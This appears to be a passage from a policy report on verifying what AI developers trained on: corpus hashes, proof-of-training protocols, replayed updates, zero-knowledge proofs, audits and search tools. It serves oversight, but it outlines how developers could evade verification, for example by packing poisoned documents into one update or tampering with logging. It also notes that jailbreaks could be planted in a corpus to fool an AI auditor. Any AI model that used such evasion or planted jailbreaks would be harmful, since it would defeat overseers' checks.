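Checking 300 shards would miss the change 97 percent of the time if the developer had altered only one shard in 10,000. A matching hash also shows only that a shard hasn't changed, so someone still has to read the shard to find pirated books or test questions that were there from the start.

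A commitment would stop a developer from quietly removing such material before an audit or a lawsuit, but it wouldn't show that the developer trained on the committed data.

A small example is *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026), a report on the Metis-1.6 models, which one researcher built from scratch. Vollmer hashed the checkpoints and the pre-training corpus, which has 805 billion tokens in 806 shards. But the report gives only the first eight digits of the corpus hash, and a home computer could find another file whose hash starts with the same eight digits in minutes. The report also came out after training, so it can't show that Vollmer had fixed the corpus before training began. It lists the models and benchmark data as available for download, but not the corpus.

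Metis-1.6 also shows that a developer can be wrong about its own training run. Vollmer had chosen an optimizer called AdaMuon, but the program never read that setting and used a different optimizer throughout pre-training. Hashes of the data couldn't have revealed the mistake, and rerunning Vollmer's code would have repeated it. A verifier would have had to build the optimizer from the written description and compare the results.

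*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a fuller record that lists the documents in each training batch and a hash of the weights after each step. Outsiders could check that nobody had edited the record, but not that the listed documents produced those weights.

### Proof of training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents a protocol to test that link. The developer gives a trusted verifier the data, the code, the settings and a series of checkpoints. The verifier checks for signs of cheating and repeats only the suspicious parts of the training run. A government that repeated the whole run for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined.

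The developer must first calculate the random seed from the hashes of all the documents and a random number of its choice. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document would completely change that order, so the developer can't invent a convenient dataset after training and claim that it produced the same model.

The verifier then uses the fact that models briefly overfit to text they have just seen. For a document *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the protocol measures

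M(d, W) = average error on held-out text − error on d.

This number jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the document, then gradually falls. The verifier tests a random 1 percent of the documents in each segment of the run. If the model didn't train on a segment's data at the claimed time, the jump is missing.

The same test can estimate how much of the claimed data a developer left out. Suppose the jump falls below some cut-off for 10 percent of held-out documents but only 1 percent of documents used in training. If the developer skipped half of the claimed documents, the jump would fall below the cut-off for about 5.5 percent of all the claimed documents.

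Finally, the verifier measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints and retrains any suspicious segments. Retraining rarely gives exactly the same weights, so the verifier accepts a segment if the difference is small compared with the distance the weights moved.

Choi and colleagues tried the protocol on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained on 8.8 billion tokens, and tested parts of it on models with up to 1 billion parameters.

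| Way to cheat | What gives it away |
|---|---|
| Join the start of one run to the end of another | the weights jump at the join, and later checkpoints have no memory of the earlier data |
| Hide the join by averaging checkpoints from the two runs | the averaged checkpoints don't overfit to the data they supposedly just saw |
| Claim data that the model never saw | too many of the claimed documents have small jumps |
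| Train on extra, undeclared data | the memory test misses it, but large additions move the weights unusually far and retraining exposes them |

The new tests take about 1.3 percent as much computation as the original training. For V4-Pro, that would cost about $400,000, based on the earlier estimate of $30 million for a full run. Retraining 1,000 of its roughly 350,000 steps would add about $85,000.

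Choi and colleagues say that the protocol can't catch a modest amount of undeclared data added in a few segments, so it can't rule out copyright violations or backdoors. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, which makes up much of the post-training of V4 and Kimi K3, because the model generates its own training text and nobody can specify the data in advance. The verifier also sees the developer's data, weights and code, and needs hardware that can repeat parts of the run.

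### Replaying one update in a hundred

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a program that checks individual training updates for undeclared data. The program records a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after every update, along with hashes of the data and the optimizer state. It also picks 1 percent of the updates at random and replays them on the developer's machines. If undeclared data went into a replayed update, the result won't match the record. Each entry in the record is signed and includes a hash of the one before, so the developer can't rewrite the record later.

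On a model with 2 billion parameters, this made training up to 19 percent slower and used up to 11 percent more memory. The same slowdown would cost V4-Pro's developer almost $6 million. But checking the record takes little compute, and it revealed added data that the earlier protocol's statistical tests missed.

The odds are the same as for the altered shards: if a developer slips undeclared text into 300 updates, the program has a 5 percent chance of replaying none of them. Liu and Sharma spread their simulated attacks evenly over training, which makes detection easier. A developer could instead put 250 poisoned documents into a single update, since V4-Pro's largest batches hold about 94 million tokens. The program would then miss them 99 percent of the time, although nobody has shown that a backdoor learned in one update would work. If an outsider had planted the poison on the web, it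 would be part of the declared data, and the record would list it as normal.

The method also works only if the developer cannot tamper with the recording program. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code to make tampering difficult, but the program runs on machines the developer controls. A large laboratory would have the engineers and the motive to break it.

Liu and Sharma say the record could let outsiders check whether a particular text was in an open-weight model's training data without seeing the rest. If Alibaba had kept such a record for Qwen2.5, researchers could have looked for exact copies of the MATH-500 problems, but they would have missed reworded ones.

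### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptographers can also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs. In principle, a developer could use one to show that its weights came from a corpus it had committed to, and nobody would need to trust the developer or see the data.

Proving a large model's full training run would take far too long for now. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image-recognition network. At that speed, V4-Pro's 350,000 steps would take about ten years, even if each were as easy to prove as one of the small network's. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) suggests starting with forms of fine-tuning that train only a small add-on and leave the original weights fixed.

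*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that these proofs also reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. This matters less for DeepSeek than for most developers because it has published most of its pre-training method, but it keeps its reward rules private.

Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by proving only how well a model predicts a given text. The developer commits to its weights, an auditor then chooses the text, and the developer proves the result. The main calculations take 131 seconds to prove for a model with 13 billion parameters. This could be useful for closed models, but anyone can already run the same test on an open-weight model. The proof also doesn't show what the model was trained on.

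### Confidential audits

An audit can answer more questions than a hash and doesn't require new cryptography. The auditor could count copies of test questions in the corpus, check licences, or estimate how many pages contain answers from OpenAI's models. The public would see only the conclusions. A scan like LLM-jp's would cost about $18,000, so computation isn't the main obstacle.

IBM already does something like this. It was the only company in the 2025 Transparency Index that gave outsiders such as auditors access to its training data (Stanford University, 2025). So a large company can do this voluntarily, though IBM's models are much smaller than DeepSeek's.

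Lawsuits have led other developers to give the opposing side access to their training data. OpenAI agreed to let representatives of authors who were suing it inspect its data, but only on an offline computer in a secure room at its headquarters, as Futurism reported. In September 2026, a US magistrate judge approved a protocol that requires Midjourney to copy all the images and videos it used to train versions 4 to 8 of its model into cloud storage run by the film studios' lawyers, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026). This gives the studios much more control than OpenAI gave the authors.

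Auditors can inspect only what the developer hands over. In a case against it, Meta identified just nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training data, and the judge called this "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. A hash of the corpus, published before training, would let an auditor in such a dispute confirm that the developer had handed over everything the hash covered.

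### Searching without downloading

A search service would let the public query the training data directly. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes the Allen Institute's tool, which uses a list of every position in the corpus, sorted in dictionary order by the text that follows each position. Each comparison halves the part of the list left to search, so finding a phrase among 33 trillion tokens would take about 45 comparisons.

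Researchers can also use OLMoTrace to check that a text is absent from training data. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) used it to confirm that 1,000 recent papers weren't in a model's pre-training data, because the study required papers the model had definitely not seen.

But the tool finds only exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that the tool often failed to rank the true source of a piece of code first if someone had renamed the variables, especially for passages longer than 15 tokens. A search that finds no match therefore doesn't rule out a reworded test question in the training data.

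A company that kept its corpus private could return only the number of matches. It would still need to limit searches, because someone could reconstruct a text by trying one possible next word after another. The company could also cheat by leaving documents out of the index, and outsiders could not detect this unless an auditor compared the index with a committed corpus.

### Publishing part of the record

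IBM has shared a web corpus without distributing the text. It donated the recipe for GneissWeb, a 10-trillion-token dataset used for its Granite models, to the Linux Foundation. Common Crawl then released the dataset's annotations, according to IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*. Others can use these annotations to find the selected pages in Common Crawl's archive. Alibaba could do the same for any part of its corpus that came from Common Crawl, since it has already labelled 30 trillion tokens. Outsiders still couldn't tell whether Alibaba had trained on exactly those pages.

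Intermediate checkpoints, which Xiaohongshu and Ant Group have released, would let outsiders look for the jumps in memorisation that Choi and colleagues describe. But Choi and colleagues saved a checkpoint every half a billion tokens. Xiaohongshu's are about 2,000 times as far apart, so most of a jump would have faded by the next checkpoint. Saving V4-Pro every 1,000 steps would produce about 350 checkpoints. At 16 bits per weight, they would take up around 1,100 terabytes, more than eight times the size of the training text.

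Post-training data is much smaller than pretraining data and can be very informative. Vollmer examined 9.34 million fine-tuning examples published by the Chinese open-source group OpenBMB and found that 74 percent came from older models, mainly DeepSeek-R1 and two of Alibaba's. In some of the R1 and Alibaba examples in Vollmer's training data, the model checked its answer four to seven times after finding it, and the larger Metis model learned to do the same.

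A developer could leave embarrassing examples out of a published dataset, but outsiders can sometimes test for this. If DeepSeek published what it said was R1's full fine-tuning set, researchers could repeat the training of R1's distilled 7-billion-parameter model for about $600 per pass through the data, then compare the result's behaviour with that of the released model. The comparison might reveal a large omission, but probably not a few missing examples.

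### What would suit the Chinese developers?

| Option | What the developer would risk | Who has done it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the corpus | evidence that could be used in court | Vollmer, for Metis-1.6 |
| Proof of training data or signed record | slower training, or showing a verifier its secrets | research teams, with small models |
| Confidential audit | leaks and unwelcome findings | IBM by choice, OpenAI and Midjourney in lawsuits |
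| Search service | searches by rights holders | the Allen Institute for AI |
| Recipe and page labels | showing rivals its filters and rights holders its sources | IBM |
| Intermediate checkpoints | giving rivals more models to build on | Xiaohongshu and Ant Group |
| Post-training data | letting rivals train on it | OpenBMB |

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot could publish a hash of the corpus before their next training run at almost no cost and without revealing any text or methods to rivals. Chinese regulators could also ask for the hash in a developer's filing, so that inspectors could later confirm they had the same corpus. The companies' lawyers might object, because a hash would make it harder to deny that a particular file had been in the corpus.

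A confidential audit is the best option for answering specific questions soon. An auditor could report how many copies of a benchmark the training corpus contains without revealing the data mixture or exposing copyrighted text. DeepSeek's contract with Concordia AI for safety tests could be a model for such an audit. Referees reviewing the R1 paper for *Nature* got DeepSeek to disclose more about its data, which suggests that questions from outsiders can lead to disclosure.

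The full protocol of Choi and colleagues would be harder for DeepSeek to accept. To repeat part of V4-Pro's training, a verifier would need suitable hardware and would probably have to know which chips DeepSeek used. That information is politically sensitive, and DeepSeek has never disclosed it. DeepSeek's routines for repeating training bit for bit would make the check technically easier, because any difference between two runs on the same kind of chip would be suspicious.

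Distrust between governments limits any option that depends on a human inspector. American officials might not believe a Chinese auditor, and DeepSeek is unlikely to give an American one its corpus. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computing cluster that both sides trust. Another idea is to have an AI system read the data and report only an agreed result, such as whether it found a banned source. In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that this could be feasible in one to four years. However, the AI system would have to resist jailbreaks, which a developer with something to hide could plant in the corpus.
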